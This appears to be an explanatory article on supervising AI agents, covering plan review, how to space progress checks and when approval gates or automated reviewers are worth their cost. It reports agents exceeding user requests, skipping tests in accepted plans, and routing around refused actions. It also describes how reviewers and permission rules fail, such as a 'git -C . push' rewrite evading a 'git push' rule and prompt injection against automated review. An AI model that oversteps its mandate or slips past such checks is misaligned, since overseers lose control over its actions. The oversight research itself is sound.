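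Some of those revisions are a matter of taste. In the *Waypoint* study, developers using ordinary plan modes made 54 requests about their plans. Only seven corrected or added something the software had to do, while 12 were about the plan's presentation and 11 asked for clarification. Rejection rates also vary between products, and *Waypoint* cites a coding system, HULA, whose users approved 82% of plans. A high rejection rate therefore doesn't show how many errors plan review catches.

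An approval also doesn't show that someone has read the plan carefully. *Waypoint* interviewed 10 software practitioners, and six described skimming plans, limiting their reading time or passing straight through the review. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the work or expected to check the result. Those can be sensible reasons to approve code changes, but not to approve sending 3,000 emails, which usually can't be undone.

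Letting people edit a plan can make it worse. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people worked with an agent on six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying a credit card bill. Three of the agent's plans were correct and three were flawed. About half of the participants could edit the plans, which the researchers then scored from 1 to 5.

Editing improved one flawed plan, raising its average score from 2.0 to between 2.3 and 2.4. That plan had combined two currency transactions in a single step, so the agent would have carried out only one of them. But editing made all three correct plans worse, lowering their scores from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8. Among people who couldn't edit the plans, between 79% and 97% trusted each flawed plan.

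He and colleagues used GPT-3.5-turbo, a very old model, and their online participants had little at stake, with a bonus of £0.05 for each high-quality plan and each correct result. The task descriptions also contained all the necessary details, so reviewers had no private knowledge to add. Plan review should be more useful when the reviewer knows something the agent doesn't, so the customer database plan should go to someone who knows how customers pay, even if an engineer is running the agent.

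*SPOQ* (2026) reports a better result from a system that divides software projects among several agents. Human review during planning and validation improved every measure of plan quality and left fewer defects in the software. These reviewers could refine the content of a project, so they had more to contribute than the participants in the everyday tasks.

An agent may not follow even a good plan. In the *Waypoint* study, agents carried out the accepted plans, and researchers checked whether they followed the changes participants had requested. With ordinary plan modes, agents failed to follow seven of 18 changes, mostly by skipping tests and final checks. With *Waypoint*, which attaches a check to each phase of the plan, they failed to follow two of 33. Participants requested different changes with each tool, so the comparison is only suggestive.

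### A procedure for the customer database

Some questions belong at the start because only the company can answer them, but others are easier to ask once the agent has seen the data. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 access to the databases, it identified 61% of the gaps in the query tasks, compared with 11% when it had only the written request. The researchers chose gaps that emerge during the work, so the difference is probably smaller in ordinary use.

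| Question | When to settle it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Should the agent delete the records or archive them? | Before step 1 | This is the goal, and only the company can decide it |
| Which customers must stay, whatever their login date? | Before step 1 | The company may have legal or commercial reasons to keep them |
| Which database should the agent use, and where is the test copy? | Before step 1 | A wrong guess could affect live records |
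| Which field contains the last login? | Don't ask | The agent can look it up |
| Should customers who pay but never log in stay? | After step 8 | People may not think of them until they see the count |
| What should the email say? | Before step 29 | No earlier step depends on it |

The person requesting the work answers the first three questions in writing. If they remember the invoice customers, they can add a rule to keep anyone who has paid in the past 18 months, because a 12-month limit could miss a customer who pays a few weeks late.

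The agent then carries out steps 1–8 with read-only access to the database. Before writing the final query, it counts the customers who haven't logged in for 12 months and checks how many of them have paid recently. It finds 3,000, including 400 who have. The agent asks whether those 400 should stay. "Can you clarify what inactive means?" would be a worse question, because the person might reply "no login for a year".

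Plan review comes next, so the reviewer sees these figures as well as the agent's intentions. The plan should list its assumptions, with the evidence for each. *Waypoint* requires any assumption not supported by evidence from the project to have either a planned check or a statement of what happens if it is false. For this run, a useful entry would be: "Customers who don't log in no longer use the service. We haven't checked this. If it is false, we will delete paying customers." A reviewer is much more likely to object to that than to "select customers with no login in 12 months".

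Finally, the person turns the decision into a test that the software runs before step 23. If the query selects anyone who has paid in the past 18 months, the software stops the run. This protects the customers even if the agent departs from the plan.

If the questions and the review take ten minutes of an engineer's time at $100 an hour, they cost about $17. In the earlier example, the wrong deletions and emails together cost $7,680 if someone noticed them after 24 hours. The procedure would pay for itself if it prevented one such mistake in every 460 runs.

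## Spacing progress checks through a long run

Plan review settles what an agent should do but can't show whether the agent has done it, so on a long run someone also has to check results along the way. Each check takes their time, but if there are too few, an early mistake can spoil everything the agent builds on it. The best spacing depends on how often the agent goes wrong, how long a check takes and how much work an error wastes.

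### What happens when a check finds an error

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) watched eight people supervise agents on five tasks, such as booking a trip and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Most people first checked whether the result was right. If it was wrong, they went through the agent's history from the beginning until they found the first bad step, told the agent what to change, and waited while it redid the work from that step onwards. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end.

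The researchers turned this sequence into a model that finds the schedule with the lowest expected time. Each step has its own probability of being right. After one wrong step, every later result is wrong too until someone fixes the error. Suppose a person has verified everything up to step i and will next check after step j. The expected time from there to the end of the run is

T[i,j] = confirm + P(no error) × V[j] + the sum, over each step m from i+1 to j, of P(first error at m) × (diagnose steps i+1 to m + correct + redo steps m to j + V[m−1])

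V[j] is the lowest expected time from step j to the end, given the best choice of later checks. V[m−1] appears because the person now knows that everything before step m is right, but the redone steps could fail again. The correction time doesn't affect the schedule, because someone has to correct every error no matter when it is found.

Each value depends mostly on values for later steps, so the solver starts at the end of the run and works backwards.

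### A five-step example

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the model with five steps that succeed with probabilities of 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. Confirming a result, inspecting a step and redoing a step each take one unit of time.

After step 4, the only option is to check after step 5. That takes one unit. There is also a 15% chance of an error, which takes one unit to diagnose and one to redo, and returns the run to step 4. So V[4] = 1 + 0.15 × (1 + 1 + V[4]), which gives 1.53.

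After step 3, there are two options. Checking after step 4 gives an expected time of 2.96, and waiting until step 5 gives 2.39, so it is better to wait. Repeating this for the earlier steps gives the values below, with the lowest in each row in bold.

| Last verified step | Next check after step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 | After step 4 | After step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | – | – | – | – | **1.53** |
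| 3 | – | – | – | 2.96 | **2.39** |
| 2 | – | – | 3.67 | 3.52 | **3.22** |
| 1 | – | 5.50 | **5.48** | 5.77 | 5.94 |
| Start | 7.69 | **7.51** | 7.85 | 8.42 | 8.89 |

Under Zhou and colleagues' printed formula and parameter values, the best schedule checks first after step 2 and then after step 5, and takes 7.51 units. The schedule they give, with checks after steps 2, 3 and 5, takes only slightly more, at 8.02 units. Checking after every step takes 8.96 units, and checking only at the end, however many attempts are needed, takes 9.68.

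Both of the better schedules have a check right after the two least reliable steps. In another of the researchers' simulations, steps 6 to 9 of a 16-step task were less reliable, and the solver placed its checks closer together there. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly recommends placing checks where agents have been seen to fail.

Automated checks also seem to work better when an event in the run triggers them than when they follow a fixed schedule. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) compared checks by a large model every three, five or seven steps with checks that started when software detected a significant event. The fixed schedule cost more on both WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks, and OSWorld. It was also less accurate on WebArena, though it was competitive on the longer tasks in OSWorld.

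### A rule of thumb for the interval

Few people will run a solver before giving an agent a task. If the steps are about equally reliable, a simpler approximation is enough. The one below is derived here and doesn't come from Zhou and colleagues. It uses five quantities:

- k: the number of steps between checks
- c: the time one check takes
- q: the probability that a step is wrong
- d: the time to inspect one step during diagnosis
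- r: the time to redo one step

Each check adds c/k to the cost of a step. If errors are rare, the chance of one in an interval of k steps is about kq. The error is about equally likely to be at any step, so on average the person inspects (k + 1)/2 steps to find it and the agent redoes (k + 1)/2 steps. The cost per step is therefore about

c/k + q(k + 1)(d + r)/2

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The total is lowest when

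k = √(2c / (q(d + r)))

Suppose a check takes 20 seconds, and inspecting and redoing a step takes another 20 seconds in total. The best interval between checks is then 10 steps if 2% of steps are wrong, and 5 steps if 8% are wrong.

The estimates don't have to be precise. The best interval is inversely proportional to the square root of the error rate, so overestimating the error rate fourfold only halves the interval. With 2% of steps wrong, checking every 10 steps adds 4.2 seconds per step, checking every 5 or every 20 steps adds 5.2 seconds, and checking every step adds 20.4 seconds.

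Computer engineers have used a formula like this since 1974, when J. W. Young worked out how often a computer should save its work in case it fails. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2024) gives the formula as √(2 × average time between failures × time to save). By this formula, a machine that fails every 20 hours and takes six minutes to save should save every two hours. The formula includes the 2 because a failure destroys half an interval's work on average. *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (2013) shows that this is true whatever the pattern of failures.

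An agent's mistake may be less obvious than a computer crash. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) studied errors that go unnoticed for a while and found that waste is lowest when the time spent saving work about equals the time lost to errors. People can use the same balance to adjust an agent's schedule without estimating q. If they spend much more time on checks than on finding and repairing errors, the checks are too close together.

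*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) derives a related rule and tests it on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model worked through chains of 16 calculations, each using the previous answer, and got about 4.9% of steps wrong. A program checked the work every k steps and, if it found an error, sent the model back to the last answer it had confirmed. When a check counted as 1, 4 or 16 model calls, the rule correctly predicted that intervals of 4, 8 and 16 steps, respectively, would have the lowest total among those tested. The formula for the interval is roughly √(c/q), where a check counts as c model calls and q is the error rate per step. It has no 2 because the model redoes the whole interval, not just the part after the error. The test is good evidence for the arithmetic, but the program caught every error, and a person checking the work will miss some.

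### Choosing the numbers for a real run

Only the fixed part of a check's time is a reason to check less often. Zhao and colleagues show that if a check takes time in direct proportion to the number of steps, the best interval is a single step. Suppose the 20-second check consists of 5 seconds to open the results and 1.5 seconds to read each of 10 steps. The total reading time is the same no matter how often the person checks, so c is 5 seconds and the best interval falls from 10 steps to 5.

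The time lost to being called away from other work belongs in c, and may be much longer than the check itself. But r should count only if someone is waiting for the agent. If inspecting a step takes 5 seconds and the person works on something else while the agent redoes its steps, d + r is 5 seconds. If each check then takes three minutes in reading and lost concentration, the best interval at a 2% error rate is 60 steps.

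You can estimate the error rate, q, from past runs. If an agent completes 80% of its 40-step runs correctly, and one bad step ruins a run, q is 1 − 0.8^(1/40), or about 0.56%. With the original 20-second times, the interval is then 19 steps, or about two checks per run.

Whoever keeps these records should count the agent's errors before anyone corrects them. *Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo, 2026) gives a theoretical example of an agent that is right 67% of the time and a reviewer who catches 70% of its errors, so the finished work is right 90% of the time. Someone who used that figure would put the agent's error rate at 10% instead of 33% and make the interval between checks almost twice as long as it should be.

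### An experiment with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues compared their schedule with a single check at the end. Participants supervised a simulated agent on three kinds of task: filling an online shopping cart in 8 steps, editing an image in 12 and cooking in the video game Overcooked in 16. The simulation fixed how long each step took and when the agent went wrong. The errors copied ones that real agents had made, such as failing to replace an out-of-stock item.

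Each participant did each kind of task twice, once with the model's checks and once with only the final check. The content differed, but the error was in the same place. The researchers varied the order and added one trial without an error, so that participants wouldn't expect an error every time.

With the model's checks, a task took an average of 229 seconds instead of 265, a saving of 13.54%. The saving was 17% for shopping, 16% for Overcooked and 7% for image editing. Participants checked more often, but each check took 38% less time because they had fewer steps to consider.

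The benefit depended heavily on where the error was:

| Position of the error | Effect of intermediate checks on total time |
|---|---|
| Early | About 29% less |
| Middle | About 2% less |
| Late | 4.5% more |

If the agent makes an error early in a run, it can build a lot of work on that error, and a check can prevent most of that wasted work. If the error comes near the end, there is little to redo however the checks are spaced, and the earlier checks have only taken up time. Nobody knows in advance where an error will be, but checks are most valuable early in a task the agent hasn't done before.

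The average probably overstates the saving in ordinary use, because every pair of trials the researchers compared contained an error. About a third of runs would have no errors at the per-step success rates they assumed, which were between 87.5% and 93%. If two extra checks added 20 seconds to each error-free run, including those runs would cut the average saving for image editing from 17 seconds to about 5. Runs with several errors would raise the average saving, but the experiment didn't include those either.

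Thirty-nine of the 48 participants (81%) preferred the intermediate checks, and seven preferred checking at the end. Most also disagreed that the checks disrupted their flow. But they had no other work to return to and the session lasted only about 15 minutes, so someone who has to leave a meeting for each check might feel differently.

The researchers tested other schedules, such as a check every four steps, only in a simulation. They placed checks at random and averaged 5,000 runs for each frequency. Their own schedule was only slightly faster than the best random one, which had the same number of checks. Getting the number of checks about right seems to matter more than their exact positions, at least when all the steps are equally reliable.

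### When a person misses the error

The model assumes that a person who looks at a wrong result will recognise it. But even in Zhou and colleagues' first study, participants failed to identify an error in 5 of 40 trials. In two of these, it was debatable whether the agent had made a mistake, as when it chose a hotel that cost slightly more but had better transport links. In the other three, participants noticed that something was wrong but overlooked the original error because they expected the agent to correct it later. Agents do sometimes correct their own errors, which the model leaves out.

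The rule of thumb can allow for missed errors. Let s be the chance that a person notices an existing error at a check. An error then lasts for about k(1/s − 1/2) steps on average, instead of k/2. If diagnosis and redoing both take proportionally longer, the best interval becomes

k = √(c / (q(d + r)(1/s − 1/2)))

With a 2% error rate and the original 20-second times, a person who notices half of all errors should check about every 6 steps instead of every 10. The formula assumes that a second look is as likely to catch an error as the first, which is often untrue. A person who doesn't know that some paying customers never log in could approve the customer query at every check. In that case, the company needs a different reviewer or different evidence, because changing the interval won't help.

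A missed error also becomes part of the state that the software saves at the check. The company should therefore keep copies from several checks, not just the latest one.

People may also check less carefully in ordinary work than in an experiment where nearly every trial contains an error. When 2% of steps are wrong, the rule of thumb gives an interval of 10 steps, and about 20% of checks find an error. If the agent becomes a hundred times more reliable, the interval grows to 100 steps and only about 2% of checks find an error, so the person checking is likely to look less closely.

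### Lengthening the interval as agents improve

More reliable agents need fewer checks, but cutting errors to a quarter only doubles the interval between checks. In Zhou and colleagues' simulation of a 16-step image-editing task, the solver placed checks after nearly every step when steps were right 70% of the time or less. At 99%, it placed a single check at the end. The rule of thumb also gives a single check at 99%, but at 70% it gives an interval of about two steps, so it is safer to use only where errors are rare.

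The success rates in the experiment came from trial runs with agents available in 2025. Current agents make fewer mistakes on tasks like these, so copying the experiment's schedule would probably mean checking too often.

The researchers suggest updating the error rate as evidence comes in. A company might start with an estimate equivalent to 10 errors in 100 steps. If the agent then makes two errors in the next 100 steps, the estimate becomes 12 in 200, or 6%, and the interval between checks grows from four or five steps to six. Old results should count for less after the model changes or a website the agent uses is redesigned. In Azevedo's theory, too, a system can safely run for less time without intervention when conditions drift faster.

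*Cadence* (2026), a system that automatically supervises coding agents, adjusts the interval between inspections without estimating an error rate. It starts with a short interval and adds a fixed number of steps, up to a maximum, each time an inspection leads only to light advice. If the agent is seriously off course, the interval returns to its starting value. With a start of 5 steps, an increase of 5 and a maximum of 20, three inspections in a row with only light advice would extend the interval to 20, and one serious problem would bring it back to 5. People could use the same rule for their own checks, but it reacts only to problems that an inspection reveals, so a careless reviewer would soon reach the maximum.

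### Why an irreversible step needs its own check

Zhou and colleagues measure every loss in time, which works for a shopping cart that nobody has paid for yet but not for an action the agent can't undo. They suggest future versions could require a check before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent appears to be.

Checking every 10 steps might be reasonable on average, but it takes no account of when the damage happens. In the customer database run, the checks would come after steps 10, 20, 30 and 40. At step 20, the agent is still testing its query. By step 30, it has deleted all 400 paying customers and emailed 80 of them.

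It is better to divide the run at the points where the consequences change, put a check at each one, and use the interval formula only within the parts. The first 22 steps do no lasting harm, so it is enough to check after step 11 and again after step 22, just before the first deletion. A check after step 28 lets someone examine the deletions before the agent sends any emails, and the last check comes after step 40. This schedule also has four checks, but two of them now come just before a serious action.

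The agent has to wait at those two points. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that if an agent continues while a review is pending, the rejection may arrive after the agent has acted on the unapproved work. At the check after step 11, the agent could safely continue, because the worst outcome is a few wasted steps.

### How far agents run between human contacts

*Measuring Agents in Production* found that most deployed agents took fewer than 10 steps before a person intervened, based on 60 responses collected between July and October 2025. In interviews, developers said they limited the number of steps because the problems were difficult, the agents planned unpredictably and responses had to be quick. None of these reasons came from calculating the best interval between checks, and the agents were less capable than today's.

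*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents. By September 2026, the collection contained about 2 million tool calls and 229,000 user prompts, an average of roughly nine calls per prompt. The median stretch of work in Claude Code lasted about 20 seconds, but the longest 0.1% lasted 55 minutes or more.

Users interrupted Claude Code in 4.5% of these stretches, and the agent stopped to ask for clarification in about 3%. Users objected far more often after the agent had stopped, when about 46% of their prompts corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure. Many developers therefore seem to check progress by giving the agent a small piece of work and looking at the result before giving it the next piece. The developers in this collection chose to publish their sessions, and about 16% of the sessions came from the company that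 makes the recording tool, so other users may work differently.

Among Anthropic staff, the average number of interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The interval formula predicts fewer interventions as an agent becomes more reliable, but staff may also have come to trust the agent more.

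The longest stretches are harder to justify. If each step takes 10 seconds, a 55-minute stretch contains 330 steps. With the original 20-second figures, the rule of thumb justifies leaving the agent alone for that long only if fewer than about one step in 54,000 is wrong. If each check takes three minutes of the person's time and they do other work while the agent redoes its steps, the threshold is about one in 1,500. Both thresholds apply only if everything the agent does in those 55 minutes can be undone.

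## Deciding which single actions need approval

An agent can do serious damage between two progress checks, and nobody could have known to schedule one just before the deletion at PocketOS. An approval gate holds a potentially dangerous action for review whenever the agent proposes it. But most of the actions a gate holds are harmless, and the reviewer has to notice the few that aren't.

Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 agent products in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* and found that 15 asked users to approve actions during a run. Sixteen let users limit what the agent could reach, and 14 let them write rules for it. Michael and Roesner (2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents in *How Agents Ask for Permission* and found large gaps in usability, transparency and user control.

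### How a coding agent decides whether to ask

In Manual mode, Claude Code compares each proposed action with rules that the user or the company has set. A deny rule blocks the action, an ask rule prompts the user and an allow rule lets the action run. Deny rules take priority over ask rules, and ask rules over allow rules, so a narrow permission can't override a broad ban. If no rule matches, Claude Code checks a built-in list of actions that need no approval, such as listing files, and asks about most other commands.

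These rules match the text of a command, and an agent can often write the same command another way. Anthropic warns that a rule against "git push", which uploads code, doesn't stop the equivalent "git -C . push".

A sandbox avoids this problem by limiting what a program can reach, whatever command it uses. By default, OpenAI's Codex can read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run local commands, but it has no network access. It needs approval for anything beyond this. If too many harmless actions cross the boundary, OpenAI's *Auto-review* recommends moving the boundary slightly, for example by adding a scratch folder. But a sandbox protects only what is outside it. If the agent can reach the live customer database from inside, it can delete records without asking.

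The table shows what people see when these products ask for a decision.

| Request | What the person sees | What a yes allows |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, one command | A short description, such as "Run the test suite", and the command | That command, once |
| Claude Code, "don't ask again" | The pattern it covers, such as "npm test *" | Every matching command in this project, including in future sessions |
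| Claude Code, plan approval | The plan and a choice of how to supervise the work | The start of work, with automated review or approval of each edit |
| Claude Code, after an automated block | A notification and a list of recently blocked actions | Another attempt at the action |
| Codex, after an automated denial | A list of up to 10 recent denials | One more attempt at that exact action, which the reviewer can still refuse |

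### What a prompt has to show

A command can look routine and still do harm. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean && make", which developers use to delete temporary files and rebuild a program. A separate file in the project determines what the command deletes. In one project it removes only the temporary files, but in another it removes the source code and its history. An approval prompt that shows only the command looks the same in both projects.

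*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests whether better prompts help. Eighty volunteers, divided into four groups, each judged 12 requests from an agent, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. In one scenario, the user allows the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know what is in the file.

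| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 s |
| The details, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around a statement of the consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 s |

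Most of the improvement came from adding information. The last design also did better than the log, but the difference could be due to chance because the 95% interval runs from about 20 percentage points fewer harmful approvals to 4 points more. For the customer database, a useful statement would be "This deletes 3,000 customers, 400 of whom have paid in the past 18 months."

Half of the requests were harmful, so these volunteers had good reason to be suspicious. When only one request in hundreds is harmful, people will probably catch a smaller share of the harmful ones.

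### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic tested that situation in a study it published in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured.

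Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused the command, while Claude Code's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The reviewer blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers refused only six that it allowed, so both caught 137 commands and neither caught 110. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), about half a percentage point more than the reviewer alone.

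The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate didn't change. Some of the testers' decline may reflect who reached the later prompts. Unless Anthropic randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared, people who approved everything quickly may have been more common among those who saw it late.

The 13.6% is hard to apply elsewhere because the testers weren't working in their own code. They had nothing to lose if the command ran, and they may have assumed that a test environment held nothing valuable. The owner of a live database has more reason to read the prompt and knows which data matters. But people who know they're being evaluated may also be more careful than usual. The study is good evidence that people miss obvious dangers when they click through prompts on someone else's project, but we can't infer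 much from it about an engineer who receives one request a week about a database they know well.

The test also suited the automated reviewer because it included only dangers that were clear from the command itself, not mistakes like the one in the customer database.

Evidence from real use also favors automated review, but it is weaker. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety system had flagged in May and June 2026. The agent did serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review. Serious harm meant anything at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. However, users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and the harm was graded by a model.

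A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that people are clicking reflexively. If one action in 500 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.8%, which is higher than the 97% approval rate for single requests that Anthropic also sees as a sign of reflexive clicking.

Willison accepted that automated review is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but pointed out that it still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He was more worried about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 such attacks succeeded against three Claude models with automated review, but Willison wanted more independent confirmation. He didn't see how any automated reviewer could stop an attack in which a project's instructions tell the agent to download test files with a package that secretly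 steals data. He concluded that it is better to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

That is the right response to the remaining 11% when a company can't accept even one failure. Neither reviewer in the study was reliable enough to protect the only copy of a database.

### How one click becomes a standing permission

People who tire of prompts often turn them off. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. According to Anthropic, 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules such as one allowing any Python program, which is almost as broad because a Python program can delete files or send data. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts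 switched off.

OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority allowed every command beginning with "python". One person's settings always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with no restrictions.

These permissions don't necessarily reflect what people want. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only three read prompts carefully. The researchers propose limiting each standing permission to a specific boundary instead of allowing any use of the tool. OpenAI similarly advises Codex users to allow "cargo test", which runs a project's tests, but not every command that begins with "python".

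### Automated review in Claude Code

Automated review is now the starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and the current documentation describe how it handles an action:

1. The software applies the user's rules. It sets aside broad permissions, such as one for all Python programs, but an ask rule still prompts the user.
2. Read-only actions and most edits to files in the project folder go ahead without review.
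3. For other actions, a separate model gives a quick yes or no. Its instructions tell it to block if in doubt.
4. If the quick check flags the action, the model considers the same material again and reasons before it decides.
5. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue.

The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve something dangerous. The software also removes the results of earlier actions, because a web page or file could contain hidden instructions.

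Anthropic tested the two stages on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents. The quick check alone flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and adding the second stage reduced this to 0.4%. But the second stage also raised the share of harmful actions missed from 6.6% to 17%, or about nine of the 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. Anthropic has since changed the model and given it more information, so the current rate may differ.

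In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

Even a low false alarm rate produces many false alarms when harm is rare. Suppose 20 of 10,000 reviewed actions are harmful. A reviewer that misses 17% of the harmful actions blocks about 17 of the 20. With a false alarm rate of 0.4%, it also blocks about 40 harmless actions, so roughly 70% of its blocks are mistakes. Returning a block to the agent first therefore makes sense, because a person who received every block would soon learn that most were mistakes.

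After automated review blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Anthropic's Claude Code pauses that review and asks the user to decide. When it runs unattended with no way to ask, the blocked action doesn't run, but the agent carries on. Anyone who relies on these prompts should therefore make sure someone is there to answer them.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI combines a reviewer with the Codex sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from the company's internal use. The agent carried out 9,280 of them inside the sandbox without review. Each of the other 720 would have interrupted a person under manual approval, but the reviewer allowed 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. Sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often than with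 manual approval.

That figure measures interruptions, and an agent with no reviewer would have none. The reviewer also denied 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent went too far, which is more relevant to safety. However, the researchers found ways to mislead it into approving commands.

OpenAI's reviewer has access to the results of earlier actions as well as the user's messages, and it can look up missing facts without changing anything. It could check whether the "inactive" customers had paid recently, but OpenAI notes that it rarely makes such checks. The software interrupts the agent after three denials in a row or 10 within the last 50 reviews.

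### Reviewing effects instead of commands

An automated reviewer can do much worse than its published figures on a different kind of work. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code deliberately ambiguous requests, such as to clean up files without specifying exactly which ones. An early version of Claude Code's automated reviewer missed 81% of the actions that went too far, partly because many were edits to project files, which it didn't review.

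Wu and colleagues addressed a different weakness by letting the reviewer see what a command does. Their system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the project with no network access. It then gives a reviewing model a short report of the effects, such as which files changed. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result; otherwise, it restores the earlier state and tells the agent why.

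Caper was tested on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task had a harmless twin with the same request and command. With Claude Code's own reviewer, harm still occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks. With Caper in its place, harm occurred in 6.9%, and Caper blocked 2.0% of the harmless twins. Making a reviewer without the report stricter led it to block 61.8% of the twins, because it could not distinguish them from the dangerous tasks.

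In one task, a user asked the agent to update a database's structure, but the update tool also deleted three tables. Claude Code's reviewer allowed the command because it was exactly what the user had asked for. Caper's report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and its reviewer blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the safe part of the update.

This works only for effects that the software can contain. An email or a change to a remote database would take effect before the reviewer decided, so the company would have to run the command against a test copy.

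### Rules that people write in advance

Another way to reduce prompts is to let people set rules in advance for whole categories of action. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared this with the alternatives. In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

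One group approved or refused each action. In another, an automated reviewer allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The remaining participants set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Approve each action | Automated review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
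| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The people who wrote their own rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they decided little in advance. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, participants had approved 133 when the agent asked. The task required no private-data actions, so choosing "never" for them would not have hindered it, but 23 of 35 people still chose "ask".

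The automated reviewer in this experiment referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who then approved 46% of them. A reviewer that finds every problem offers little protection if people approve almost half of the actions it refers to them.

Not all of these approvals were mistakes. Most people let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, and many may have been glad it offered. The study also involved no real money or data. Yan added participants to the group with its own rules after random assignment had finished, although the original sample gave a similar result. The difference from automated review was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

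Software developers describe themselves as more careful. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, who could choose more than one answer, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. About a third said they had become less careful over time. These are self-reports, and the results from the 1,053 testers suggest that they may overstate how careful developers are.

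The survey is more useful for showing which actions people think should need approval. Almost everyone was comfortable with read-only access, but 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. Over half would never let an agent act as the system's administrator. While 69% were less willing to allow deletion, only 23% ruled it out. Their willingness depends partly on whether they can undo the deletion. Salerno and colleagues recommend that a prompt show whether an action is reversible and how to recover from it.

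A refusal can be ambiguous. In an interview study, one participant refused several requests, after which the agent stopped asking and continued by another route. The participant couldn't tell whether the new route avoided what they had refused. A person who refuses should therefore say what is off limits. "Don't delete anyone who has paid" is clearer than a bare "no" to one deletion command.

### When a gate is worth its cost

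A gate is worth having if the loss it prevents is greater than the cost of asking:

s · p · L > c

- s: the catch rate, the chance that the reviewer stops the action if it is harmful
- p: the probability that the action is harmful
- L: the loss if the harmful action goes ahead
- c: the cost of asking, including the reviewer's time, the agent's wait and harmless actions wrongly refused

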